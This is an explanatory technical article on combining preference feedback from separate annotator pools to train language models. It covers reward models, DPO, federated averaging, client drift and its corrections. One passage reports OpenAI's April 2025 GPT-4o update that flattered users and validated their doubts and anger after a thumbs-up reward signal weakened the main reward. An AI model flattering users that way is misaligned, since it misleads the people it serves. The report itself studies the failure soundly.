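# Aggregating human feedback from distributed annotator pools for training AI

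## How human feedback trains a model, and why it may stay in separate places

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large amount of it. They then train the model on human judgements of its answers, because fluent prediction alone does not make a helpful or safe assistant. They usually gather those judgements in one place. But the people who make them may work for different labelling contractors, hospitals or companies, live under different countries' laws, or give feedback individually on their phones, and whoever holds their feedback may be unable or unwilling to share it. An *annotator pool* is a group whose feedback one party collects and holds together. The main proposal for training one model on many pools at once is federated learning, in which data holders keep their data and share only updates computed from it.

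### From a choice to a trained model

Training on human feedback starts with preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person preferred. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early software framework for federated training of language models, gives an example in which the prompt asks how to make a bomb, the preferred answer declines, and the other starts listing the steps. Most pairs are less clear-cut. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two public datasets that researchers often use, HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences. The meaning of "preferred" differs between them. An HH-RLHF example is a conversation with two candidate final replies, one of which annotators judged more helpful and less harmful. In Stanford Human Preferences, the two answers are people's replies to a Reddit post, and the label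 comes from community votes.

A label only compares two answers, while training a language model by trial and error calls for a number. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score r. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

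Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, training adjusts the reward model to lower the average of

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score changes no prediction. Reward models from two hospitals can therefore make the same prediction for every pair even if their scores have different zero points.

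In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed far enough, this finds text that scores well and reads badly. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a fixed copy of the policy from before this stage:

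maximise the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to the prompt, π₀(y) is the reference model's probability, and β sets how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above is π*(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, hence share Z, and Z cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

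−log σ(h), with h = β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)).

At the start, the policy equals the reference, h is 0, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each step then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, an effect that weakens as h grows. The policy can change a lot before the loss falls much. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one has reached only h = 0.14, a predicted preference of 53%. The loss depends on both the policy and the reference model, so sites with different reference models train towards different targets, a problem known as reference drift.

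Federated work has taken both routes. Ye and colleagues chose DPO because it has one stage instead of two. They also considered reinforcement learning unstable, and restarting a failed run across many participants takes a lot of resources. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) considered training the language model itself too demanding for users' devices. Their participants train only a model that evaluates answers, and the central party does the rest of the training.

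### How the leading laboratories collect feedback

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it hires workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data created by the company, its vendors and experienced professionals, and interactions from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data, user data and reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback", and Google (2026) lists human-preference data again in a training summary from July 2026. According to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Anthropic may also train on Claude chats unless the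 user opts out, under terms in force since 25 September 2025. It may still process what an opted-out user reports through the feedback tools.

Federated preference training does not appear in any of these accounts. Its absence proves little, because the accounts are short and cover data sources more than algorithms, but they contain no evidence that any leading model was trained this way.

Feedback is also hard to combine when one company holds all of it, because the company still has to weight each signal correctly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update within days. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes together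 had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with a small number of users.

### Few large sites or many small ones

A *site* is the organisation or device that holds one pool's feedback and computes on it, and the *server* is the party that combines what the sites send. The term "federated learning" covers two very different situations.

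In the cross-silo setting, the sites are a handful of organisations, such as three labelling contractors, a dozen hospitals, or one public body per country. Each holds thousands of pairs, owns suitable hardware, has signed a contract, and can take part in every round of training. In the cross-device setting, the sites are phones, perhaps millions of them, with a few pairs on each. Wu and colleagues design for this second setting. A user asks a language model everyday questions, receives two replies to each, and picks one. The picks stay with the user, and the server calls on a random sample of users in each round. Any phone may drop out halfway, but no single phone matters much to the result, whereas a hospital that drops out may take most of the medical feedback with it.

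### The argument over pooling

*Vision Paper* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026), a position paper from Iowa State University, states the case against pooling most strongly. It argues that nearly all work on preference training rests on an unexamined "centralization assumption", and that distributed training should become the default.

Wu and colleagues' first reason is privacy. A clinician's rating of a diagnostic answer may be tied to a patient's record, and a lawyer's rating may disclose privileged deliberation. They cite the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR), which limits how much data a company may collect and what it may reuse the data for, along with American health-privacy law and the Brazilian and Chinese equivalents. In the abstract they warn of AI that is "legally noncompliant", but in the body of the paper they concede that compliance depends on consent, de-identification,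 contracts and jurisdiction. They also call federated training with added privacy protection "architecturally compliant", but that is for a regulator to decide. They add that most users are unwilling to share their prompts and preferences. That may be true of intimate ones, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already train on users' conversations under opt-out terms. The privacy argument is much stronger for a hospital than for ordinary chat.

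Commercial secrecy probably deserves more attention than it gets in this literature. A firm's prompts show what it is working on, and its preferred answers show how its experts think. For a labelling contractor, the judgements are the product it sells. Ye and colleagues cite BloombergGPT, a finance model that drew on forty years of private financial data, as a sign of how valuable such data is.

Another reason to keep data in separate places is representation. Jiang and colleagues argue that central annotation tends to draw on people whom a developer can easily recruit, check and pay, and so over-represents English-speaking, Western and high-income views. If data could stay on site, a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could contribute without giving up control of it. This would remove one obstacle to taking part, but somebody would still have to find and equip each site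 and pay its annotators.

Their remaining arguments are about scale and resilience. They expect the cost of central annotation to grow faster than its volume, but give no figures. They also argue that one poisoned central dataset corrupts every model trained on it, whereas a hostile site controls only its own contribution. But a hostile annotator in a central dataset also controls only their own contribution, and the developer can at least read the labels in that dataset.

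The most obvious objection to distributed training is that central training already works. Jiang and colleagues answer that regulation and scale are changing the conditions, and that research has to start before the old method fails. In their own small experiment, however, distributed training did worse. With 120 preference pairs, five simulated sites and a model of about 16 million parameters, training on the pooled data brought the DPO loss down to about 0.42, while the best distributed version reached only about 0.55. The gap at full size can't be estimated from a model that small. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which itself proposes a federated method, describes existing ones as often requiring a lot of computation and communication and as highly sensitive to differences between sites' preferences.

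Auditing is also harder, as Jiang and colleagues concede. A developer who has the feedback data can trace a model's bad habit to the pairs behind it, find the careless annotator and retrain the model, but this isn't possible when the server receives only updates. They suggest filtering the models that sites upload, restricting the combined update to a safe set, or requiring every site to train on common safety data. These measures guard against bad outcomes but don't help the developer trace them to their source.

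The last objection concerns ownership. Some designs have no server, and each site averages its model with its neighbours'. If such a network produces a harmful model, there may be no one who can expel a bad participant or answer to a court. Jiang and colleagues reply that the members can be known institutions under contract, with tamper-evident logs and a small group of auditing sites. They accept this compromise as the practical target. Designs with a server mostly avoid the problem, since whoever runs the server can be the accountable owner.

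### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, FedAvg, works in rounds. Each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current model to the sites taking part.
2. Each site starts from that model and takes several training steps on its own pairs, lowering the reward-model loss or the DPO loss.
3. Each site sends back its changed model and keeps its pairs.
4. The server replaces the old model with a weighted average of the returned ones, usually weighting each site by its share of the data.

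Suppose three sites hold 600, 300 and 100 pairs, and one number inside the model starts the round at 1.00. The sites return 1.10, 1.20 and 0.60. The new value is the average weighted by number of pairs, 0.6 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 1.08. The number rises slightly, even though the smallest site returned a much lower value.

Jiang and colleagues also weight participants by data size in their federated objective, which matters for the argument about representation. A clinic with 500 pairs beside a contractor with 499,500 gets a thousandth of the total weight, just as it would if both had sent their pairs to one database. To give the clinic more influence, someone has to choose different weights, and a central developer can do that too.

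If every site took one plain gradient step on all its data, the average would equal one step of central training on the pooled pairs. Sites take several steps so they can communicate less often, and the equality no longer holds. Each site's model moves toward the optimum for its own data, and the average of these models may not reach the optimum for the pooled data. This error, called *client drift*, grows with the number of local steps and the differences between pools.

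### What a site can send

A whole model is only one of the things that can travel.

| What the site sends | What the server does with it | Size of a message |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | Trains on them directly | One bit per pair, plus the text if the server lacks it |
| Gradients | Averages them and takes one step | One number per trained weight, at every step |
| Model weights | Averages them after several local steps | One number per trained weight, once a round |
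| Votes | Counts which answer more sites or judges favour | One bit per comparison |
| Scores | Combines them into one reward | One number per answer |
| Noisy statistics | Adds up counts or averages that sites have blurred with random noise | A few numbers |

Votes and scores are tiny, but the site, or a judge model it has trained, must see the answers being judged. Gradients and weights require no shared text but are much larger. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a model with 70 billion parameters, at four bytes each, comes to 280 gigabytes per site per round.

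Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the amount of data sites exchange. It freezes the model's weight matrices and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to each chosen matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 entries, 128 times fewer than W. Sites train and send only these added matrices, called the LoRA adapter.

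Jiang and colleagues give two incompatible sizes for a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model. In one passage they report a reduction of about 2,000 times, which would leave 3.5 million weights, or 14 megabytes. In another they report 168 million weights, or about 670 megabytes, a reduction of only 42 times. A direct count for a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B (32 layers, 4,096 wide, with feed-forward matrices 11,008 wide) falls between the two. Adapters on the four attention matrices of each layer have 17 million weights, or 67 megabytes, and including the feed-forward matrices brings the total to 40 million weights, or 160 megabytes. Ye and colleagues report that 100 rounds take one to two hours of training per site on a single graphics card. Over that many rounds, adapters of these sizes add up to roughly 7 to 16 gigabytes in each direction. That is little data for a hospital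 but a lot for a phone on a mobile contract, and the phone would also need the memory to do the training.

LoRA adds a complication to step 4. The change to the model is the product BA, and the average of several products is not the product of the averages. For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one site returns B = 1 and A = 1 while another returns B = −1 and A = −1. The product is +1 at both sites, so the average change should also be +1. But a server that averages the Bs and the As separately gets zero for each and leaves the model unchanged.

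## Combining reward-model gradients from several pools

Feedback kept in separate pools trains the same reward model as central training if the sites exchange gradients at every step and the server weights them by number of pairs. The model changes if the sites take many local steps between exchanges, the server weights the gradients differently, or sites miss some exchanges.

### The gradient of one pair

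Let m be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, call this difference the reward margin. The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(m). The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the loss changes with m at the rate

−σ(m)(1 − σ(m))/σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)).

The chain rule turns this into a gradient over the model's weights θ:

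g = −(1 − σ(m)) × (∇r(y⁺) − ∇r(y⁻)),

where ∇r is the direction in θ that raises an answer's score fastest. A training step moves θ against g, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability that the model still gives to the choice the annotator did not make. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the preferred answer leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2. It never exceeds 1, and this ceiling turns out to matter a good deal when pools disagree.

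Several people may judge the same two answers. Suppose a share p of them prefer answer 1, and let d be answer 1's score minus answer 2's. Each judgement for answer 1 contributes −(1 − σ(d)) to the slope of the loss, and each judgement for answer 2 contributes σ(d). The average slope is

−p(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p)σ(d) = σ(d) − p.

Training comes to rest where σ(d) = p, which means d = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p.

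### One exchange per step

Site i holds nᵢ of the n pairs. It adds up the gradients of its pairs, divides by nᵢ and sends the result, gᵢ, to the server. The server multiplies each gᵢ by nᵢ/n and adds up the products. The nᵢ cancels, leaving the sum of all the pair gradients divided by n, which is the gradient a central computer would calculate from the pooled pairs. If a distributed run and a central run start from the same model, they therefore have the same model after every step.

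The equality holds only if every site takes part and computes its gradient on the same model, and the server applies the optimiser. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the equality fails even with one local step if every site runs its own Adam and the server averages the results. It also fails if sites clip their gradients or add noise to them for privacy. Sites that use small random batches match a central run exactly only if that run draws the same pairs, but they match it on average if batch sizes are proportional to pool sizes.

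Large developers already use data-parallel training, in which groups of machines each compute a gradient on their share of the data and average the gradients at every step. Spreading such a run over several data centres changes its speed and cost but not what the model learns.

In synchronised training, every machine has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. A single synchronised run did useful work 40% of the time, even though it could carry on with the surviving machines. Splitting the chips into eight groups that train independently and periodically exchange results raised this to 80%. The method builds on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which resembles FedAvg. Each group takes many local steps, and the server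 then treats the average change as if it were a gradient.

### Weighting by pair, by person or by pool

Weighting by number of pairs reproduces central training, but nothing makes that the right choice. Suppose a contractor's 60 annotators have made 9,000 judgements about one pair of answers and prefer answer 1 in 40% of them. A hospital's 20 clinicians have made 1,000 judgements and prefer it in 80%. If annotators within each pool judge alike, the model's prediction depends on the unit the server counts:

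| Unit of weight | Contractor's weight | Hospital's weight | Predicted share for answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 0.90 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Person | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Pool | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% |

The labels are identical in all three rows. Weighting by pair is suitable when all annotators are trying to measure the same thing and more measurements reduce noise. It is harder to defend when annotators in different pools hold different values, because the party that paid for the most labels has the most influence. With weighting by pool, however, an organisation could double its influence by splitting itself in two.

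Published methods weight pools differently, with little discussion of the choice. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* weights each pool by its number of preference pairs. Kim's doctoral dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (2026), gives an algorithm that averages the returned models equally. One of its datasets has 144,502 judgements of Reddit summaries by 34 annotators, each treated as a site, so equal averaging gives an annotator with a few hundred judgements as much weight as one with many thousands.

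The weights change again when some participants miss a round, and published rules handle this differently. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* divides by the number of pairs held by the participating sites, so an absent pool's weight passes to the others for that round. Wu and colleagues' rule for sampled users keeps each user's weight fixed and multiplies the total by M/A, where M is the number of users and A the number sampled. This is correct on average, but in any one round the weights add up to 1 only if the sampled users hold their proportionate share of the total weight. Otherwise, the formula scales the whole model up or down. For a design with several shared models, Kim uses a more cautious rule, also from Wu and colleagues, that assigns the absentees' weight to the old model.

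Absences roughly cancel out over many rounds if they are random, but not if one hospital's computers are always busy when training runs.

Letting sites report whenever they are ready makes the problem worse. In *HeLoCo*, Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026) trained language models with five workers whose steps took between 0.74 and 7.50 seconds. The fastest worker supplied 58.2% of all updates, and the two slowest together supplied 12%. When each worker trained on a different language, the fastest had English. If each had instead trained on feedback from a different annotator pool, the pools with faster processors would have had more influence on the model. Adjusting the number of local steps to each worker's speed brought each worker's share of updates to between 19% and 22%, but did not consistently improve the model's loss.

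Douillard and colleagues weight each group of machines by tokens × (tokens/steps), where tokens are the pieces of text the group has processed since the last exchange. A group that has failed gets a weight of 0. If two groups take the same number of steps but one processes twice as much text per step, it gets four times the weight. This is reasonable when each group processes part of one dataset, because more text gives a better estimate of the same thing. Applied to annotator pools, the rule would give a hospital whose machines process twice as much text per step four times the influence, for reasons unrelated to its clinicians' judgement.

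### Where FedAvg settles

Taking several local steps changes the model even when the sites are weighted correctly and every site participates. The effect is easiest to calculate when each site i has a quadratic loss ½aᵢ(x − xᵢ)², where x is a single model parameter, xᵢ is the value that minimizes the site's loss, and aᵢ is the curvature, which measures how fast the loss rises on either side of xᵢ. The best value for the pooled data is the average of the xᵢ weighted by wᵢaᵢ, where wᵢ is the site's share of the data.

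A gradient step of size η changes x by −ηaᵢ(x − xᵢ), which multiplies the distance to xᵢ by 1 − ηaᵢ. After K steps the site has covered a fraction

cᵢ = 1 − (1 − ηaᵢ)ᴷ

of the distance from the shared model to its own optimum. FedAvg settles where the sites' movements cancel, so that the sum of wᵢcᵢ(xᵢ − x) is zero:

x = Σ wᵢcᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢcᵢ.

With one local step, cᵢ equals ηaᵢ, so η cancels and x is the pooled optimum. As K grows, every cᵢ approaches 1 (provided ηaᵢ is below 1), so x approaches an average of the local optima whose weights don't depend on the curvatures.

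For example, take two equal sites and a step size of 0.5. One has a flat loss, with curvature 0.1 and optimum 5, and the other has a steep loss, with curvature 1 and optimum −1. The pooled optimum is −0.45, close to the steep site's optimum, because the flat site's loss rises more slowly away from its own. FedAvg converges to −0.45 with one local step, 0.72 with 10 and 1.88 with 50. As the number of local steps grows, the result approaches 2, halfway between the two optima.

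Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, derives the same formula for models with many weights, where each curvature is a matrix. The settling point differs from the pooled optimum only if the sites differ in both their optima and their curvatures. The formula does not contain the server's step size, so a larger server step size only reaches the same wrong point sooner. In Patel's simulation of five machines, the outcome depended on whether η was above or below 1/(HK), where H is the largest curvature. Above it, more local steps moved the result towards the average of the local optima. Below it, the result approached the pooled optimum, because even many local steps added up to a small movement.

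*On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (2019) proved, for a linear regression example, that FedAvg with a constant step size and more than one local step can settle away from the optimum, even if the steps are small. *FedSplit* (2020) noted that this error vanishes in the special case where all sites share an optimum, but called that case unrealistic. According to *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021), the point where FedAvg settles for quadratic losses depends, to a first approximation, on η(K − 1), where η is the step size and K is the number of local steps.

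Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, interpreted client drift more favourably. Taking local steps is equivalent to ordinary training on a slightly different loss, which is quicker to minimise because its curvature is more even. On this view, FedAvg trades accuracy for speed, and the number of local steps controls the trade-off. This is acceptable if the lost accuracy is a small amount of prediction error, but when the model is learning preferences, the loss can change which answer ranks highest.

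### Three pools and one pair of answers

Three pools of equal size judge the same two answers. Pool A prefers answer 1 in 99% of its judgements, while pools B and C each prefer it in 20%. Training on the pooled judgements fits the overall share, (99 + 20 + 20)/3 = 46.3%, with a score difference of log(0.463/0.537) = −0.147, so the reward model slightly favours answer 2.

Suppose instead that each site trains its own copy until it converges, and the server averages the copies. Pool A's copy reaches a score difference of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.595. Pools B and C each reach log(0.20/0.80) = −1.386. The average is

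(4.595 − 1.386 − 1.386)/3 = 0.608,

which corresponds to a 64.7% chance of preferring answer 1. The reward model now favours answer 1, although most of the judgements and two of the three pools favour answer 2.

FedAvg moves from one result to the other as the number of local steps rises. With gradient steps of size 1 and enough rounds for the average to settle, the outcomes are:

| Local steps per round | Score difference | Predicted share for answer 1 |
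|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.147 | 46.3% |
| 10 | −0.08 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.45 | 61% |
| Until convergence | 0.608 | 64.7% |

The preference reverses at about 17 local steps, so in this case choosing between 10 steps and 100 also decides whose taste prevails, which few people making that choice would expect.

The two procedures disagree because they average different quantities. Pooled training averages shares, which cannot exceed 100%, while averaging converged models averages log-odds, which have no upper limit. If pool A had preferred answer 1 in 90% of its judgements, pooled training would have predicted 43.3% and the averaged model 45.2%, so both would have favoured answer 2. Going from 90% to 99% adds only three points to the pooled prediction, but it doubles pool A's log-odds and moves the averaged model's prediction above 50%. The strength of a pool's preference therefore affects the averaged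 model much more than the pooled one, where it adds only a few votes. If pool A were unanimous, its copy of the model would have no finite optimum. The score difference would keep growing for as long as the copy trained, so pool A's influence on the average would depend on when training stopped.

Pool A is the flat site in the quadratic formula. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss at a pool's optimum is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for pool A and 0.16 for pools B and C. Pool A's loss barely changes near its distant optimum, because a model that predicts 98% or 99% has almost no error left to correct. Unlike pooled training, long local training does not account for this flatness.

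A share of 99% is poor evidence that a pool's members feel strongly. It may mean that 99 people in 100 have the same mild preference, or that answer 2 contains an obvious mistake. The averaged result is also sensitive to single judgements. If each pool made 100 judgements and one person in pool A changed their mind, the averaged model's prediction would fall from 64.7% to 59.2%, while the pooled prediction would fall from 46.3% to 46.0%. A pool that cares a great deal might still deserve to outweigh two that are nearly indifferent, but a developer who wants intensity to count would do better to ask annotators how strongly they feel.

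The example has a single trained number, the score difference. In a real reward model, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the sites' scores only if the scores depend linearly on the trained weights, as they do when sites train just the final layer of an otherwise frozen network. When sites train earlier layers too, the averaged model's scores can differ from that average, so the example shows a direction of error but not its size.

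### How much drift recent tests find

The most relevant test, in Kim's dissertation, uses 40 simulated users in four groups with opposing preferences, such as for elementary or PhD-level explanations. The reward model is built on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. It reads both answers together and picks one, which makes it closely related to a Bradley–Terry scorer. Kim trained it with 1, 5, 15 and 30 local steps per round and compared each run with central training on the pooled pairs, using the same amount of computation.

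Before any further training, both kinds of model were close to 50% accuracy, as expected when the groups contradict each other. Kim then fine-tuned each model for 80 steps on each user's own pairs. The federated and central versions did about equally well when federated training had used one local step, but the federated version did better as the number of local steps rose. This agrees with the theory that one step per exchange changes little and that more steps change what the model learns. The improvement is evidence that federated training with more local steps gives personal models a better starting point, but it doesn't show whether the shared model represented the 40 users more fairly.

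In most tests of ordinary language and image training, drift does little harm. When *LoDAdaC* (2026) increased local steps from 1 to 50, accuracy fell by about 1% on an image-recognition task and loss worsened by less than 1% on a small text dataset. Douillard and colleagues exchanged each part of the model once every 24 steps and matched data-parallel training in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for the data-parallel version. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review written for policymakers, reports that methods like DiLoCo do not get worse when workers hold different kinds of data. However, *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that more local steps make DiLoCo worse, because the copies move further apart before the server averages them.

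These results are probably weak evidence about pools that disagree. A large model can learn English from one worker and German from another with little conflict, since no sentence has to be in both languages. The workers' optima then nearly coincide, which is the special case in *FedSplit*. Two pools that label the same pair in opposite ways have no common optimum, and a bigger model won't create one unless it has information about whose judgement it is predicting.

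### Reducing client drift

The most dependable correction is to take fewer local steps between exchanges. Exchanging after every step eliminates the error but requires more communication. If each site sends a 67-megabyte LoRA adapter after each of 3,000 training steps, it sends 201 gigabytes in total, compared with 6.7 gigabytes if it sends the adapter every 30 steps. Frequent exchanges also increase the time spent waiting for the slowest site. A smaller learning rate reduces drift without adding messages per round, but training then needs more rounds.

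FedProx keeps the local steps and adds a penalty, ½α(x − x₀)², for moving away from the shared model x₀. For a quadratic loss, a site that trains to convergence under this penalty covers a fraction aᵢ/(aᵢ + α) of the distance to its own optimum. These fractions replace the cᵢ in the formula for the settling point. With no penalty they all equal 1. With a very strong penalty they are nearly proportional to the curvatures, as the pooled optimum requires. In the example of the flat and steep sites, the average of the local optima is 2 and the pooled optimum is −0.45. A penalty of α = 1 moves the settling point to −0.08, and α = 10 moves it to −0.41. Much like a smaller learning rate, the stronger penalty improves accuracy but requires more rounds. Each round closes only about 5% of the remaining distance with α = 10, compared with 30% with α = 1.

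SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of the local steps. Each site stores a control variate cᵢ, an estimate of its own gradient from earlier rounds, and the server sends out the average of these estimates, c. A site then takes each local step along

gᵢ(x) − cᵢ + c.

SCAFFOLD corrects each site's local gradient by subtracting an estimate of that site's own slope and adding an estimate of the average slope across sites. At the pooled optimum of the three-pool example, the slopes are −0.527 for pool A and 0.263 each for pools B and C, which average to zero. Under plain FedAvg, each site follows its own slope away from that point. Under SCAFFOLD, once the estimates are accurate, the correction cancels each site's slope, so no site moves and the shared model stays at the pooled optimum however many local steps the sites take.

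This removes the error in theory, but it roughly doubles the traffic, because the control variates are as large as the updates. Each site must also keep its estimate from one round to the next, and a phone that takes part once a month would return with a month-old estimate. *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that SCAFFOLD's theoretical speed does not depend on how much the sites differ, but that in deep learning it falls short of the theory and practitioners still prefer FedAvg.

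*Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) compared these methods on predicting deaths in hospital, with hospitals or care units as the sites. SCAFFOLD produced a better shared model than the other methods, but it failed when the sites used the adaptive optimiser that suited the others. It worked with plain gradient steps, although the best learning rate differed a hundredfold between two databases. The other methods caught up when each care unit fine-tuned the shared model on its own patients. FedProx did not beat FedAvg even where the care units differed strongly, scoring 0.276 against 0.279 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the model picks out the patients who die. Mortality records contain no conflicting opinions, so the ranking may not carry over to reward models. SCAFFOLD's problem with adaptive optimisers is more likely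 to carry over, since language-model training relies on them.

Al Asif and colleagues designed HeLoCo's correction for late updates from slow machines, and it could do harm if applied to annotator pools. The server compares each part of an incoming update with the recent direction of the shared model and shrinks any component that points the other way. On multilingual text, with models of 15 million parameters, this lowered the loss by up to 3.3% compared with an earlier correction. With annotator pools, the recent direction would mostly come from whichever pools report most often. The server would weaken an update that opposes this direction, even though the update might come from people who disagree rather than being out of date.

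## Training the language model itself across sites

Sites can also skip the shared reward model and train the policy directly. Each site runs DPO or reinforcement learning on its own feedback, and the server averages the resulting language models. This requires every site to run the full language model, and the developer has no reward model to inspect or reuse. Client drift remains a problem. In DPO, h replaces the reward model's score difference, so long local training can reverse a majority preference, as it did with the three pools.

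### Federated DPO

Ye and colleagues proposed federated DPO in 2024 as the last stage of training for a model that can already follow instructions. Each site trains LoRA adapters with the DPO loss, and FedAvg averages the adapters instead of whole models. Within a site, one training step on one pair goes as follows.

1. The site computes the log-probability of both answers under the current policy and under the reference model.
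2. It combines these four numbers into h.
3. It moves the weights along βσ(−h) × (∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

The factor σ(−h) works like 1 − σ(m) in the reward model's gradient, so pairs the model has already learned add little to the gradient. If the reference stays fixed, a site can compute the reference's log-probabilities once and store them.

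Ye and colleagues left conflicting preferences to later work. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, includes them in a mathematical analysis of the same procedure.

### A bound on convergence

Suppose training lasts R rounds. In each round the server samples S of the N sites, and each sampled site takes E local steps of size η. The analysis describes the data with two numbers. Gradient noise, ζ², is the variance that comes from computing a gradient on a small batch. Heterogeneity, κ², is the average squared distance between one site's gradient and the pooled gradient. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the weights change, and D the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. If η is small enough, the theorem states that the squared gradient of the pooled DPO loss, averaged over the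 rounds, is at most

2D/(ηER) + 8Lηζ²/S + 16L²η²Eκ² + 16L²η²E²ζ²/S.

| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 2D/(ηER) | Training has not finished | More rounds, more local steps, larger steps |
| 8Lηζ²/S | Small batches give noisy gradients | More sites per round, smaller steps |
| 16L²η²Eκ² | Sites drift towards their own optima | Fewer local steps, smaller steps |
| 16L²η²E²ζ²/S | Noise builds up during local training | Fewer local steps, more sites, smaller steps |

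Extra local steps reduce the first term and increase the last two. With a step size proportional to 1/√R, all four terms shrink as training goes on, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

A small gradient means only that training has nearly stopped changing the policy. If two equal pools give opposite labels to every pair, the gradient is zero when the policy is indifferent between the answers. This policy would meet the theorem's criterion, even though it reflects neither pool's preferences.

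The analysis also derives L and ζ² for DPO instead of assuming them. Both grow in proportion to the length of the answer, so doubling the length halves the largest step size the theorem allows. The derivation requires a log-linear policy, in which the trained weights multiply fixed features of the text. This describes a network in which only the final layer is trained. It excludes LoRA and training the inner layers of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The theory also assumes plain gradient steps, not Adam. The paper argues that its qualitative conclusions should extend to neural policies whose gradients change smoothly, but it does not derive the constants for them.

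### Gaps in the proofs

The proof does not establish the theorem. It reaches a bound containing a fixed term, 2κ², which neither more rounds nor smaller steps can reduce. It then replaces this term with others that shrink with η, on the grounds that η is small, but a small η makes those terms too small to bound a fixed quantity. The 2κ² is probably an artefact of the proof method, because with one local step and every site taking part, federated DPO is ordinary gradient descent on the pooled pairs, which has no such fixed error term.

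When the server samples only some of the sites, the stated bound can fail. Suppose two sites have losses ½(x − a)² and ½(x + a)². The paper uses examples of this type and treats them as satisfying its assumptions. Here L is 1, κ² is a² and there is no gradient noise. Each round, the server picks one site at random, and that site takes one step of size 0.01. Even if training starts at the pooled optimum, x = 0, each round pushes the model towards one site or the other. The average squared gradient settles at 0.0050κ², above the theorem's bound of 0.0016κ². The bound lacks a term for the randomness in which sites the server samples. This matters in practice for annotator pools because a server that samples a few disagreeing pools at a time will keep pulling the model back and forth between them.

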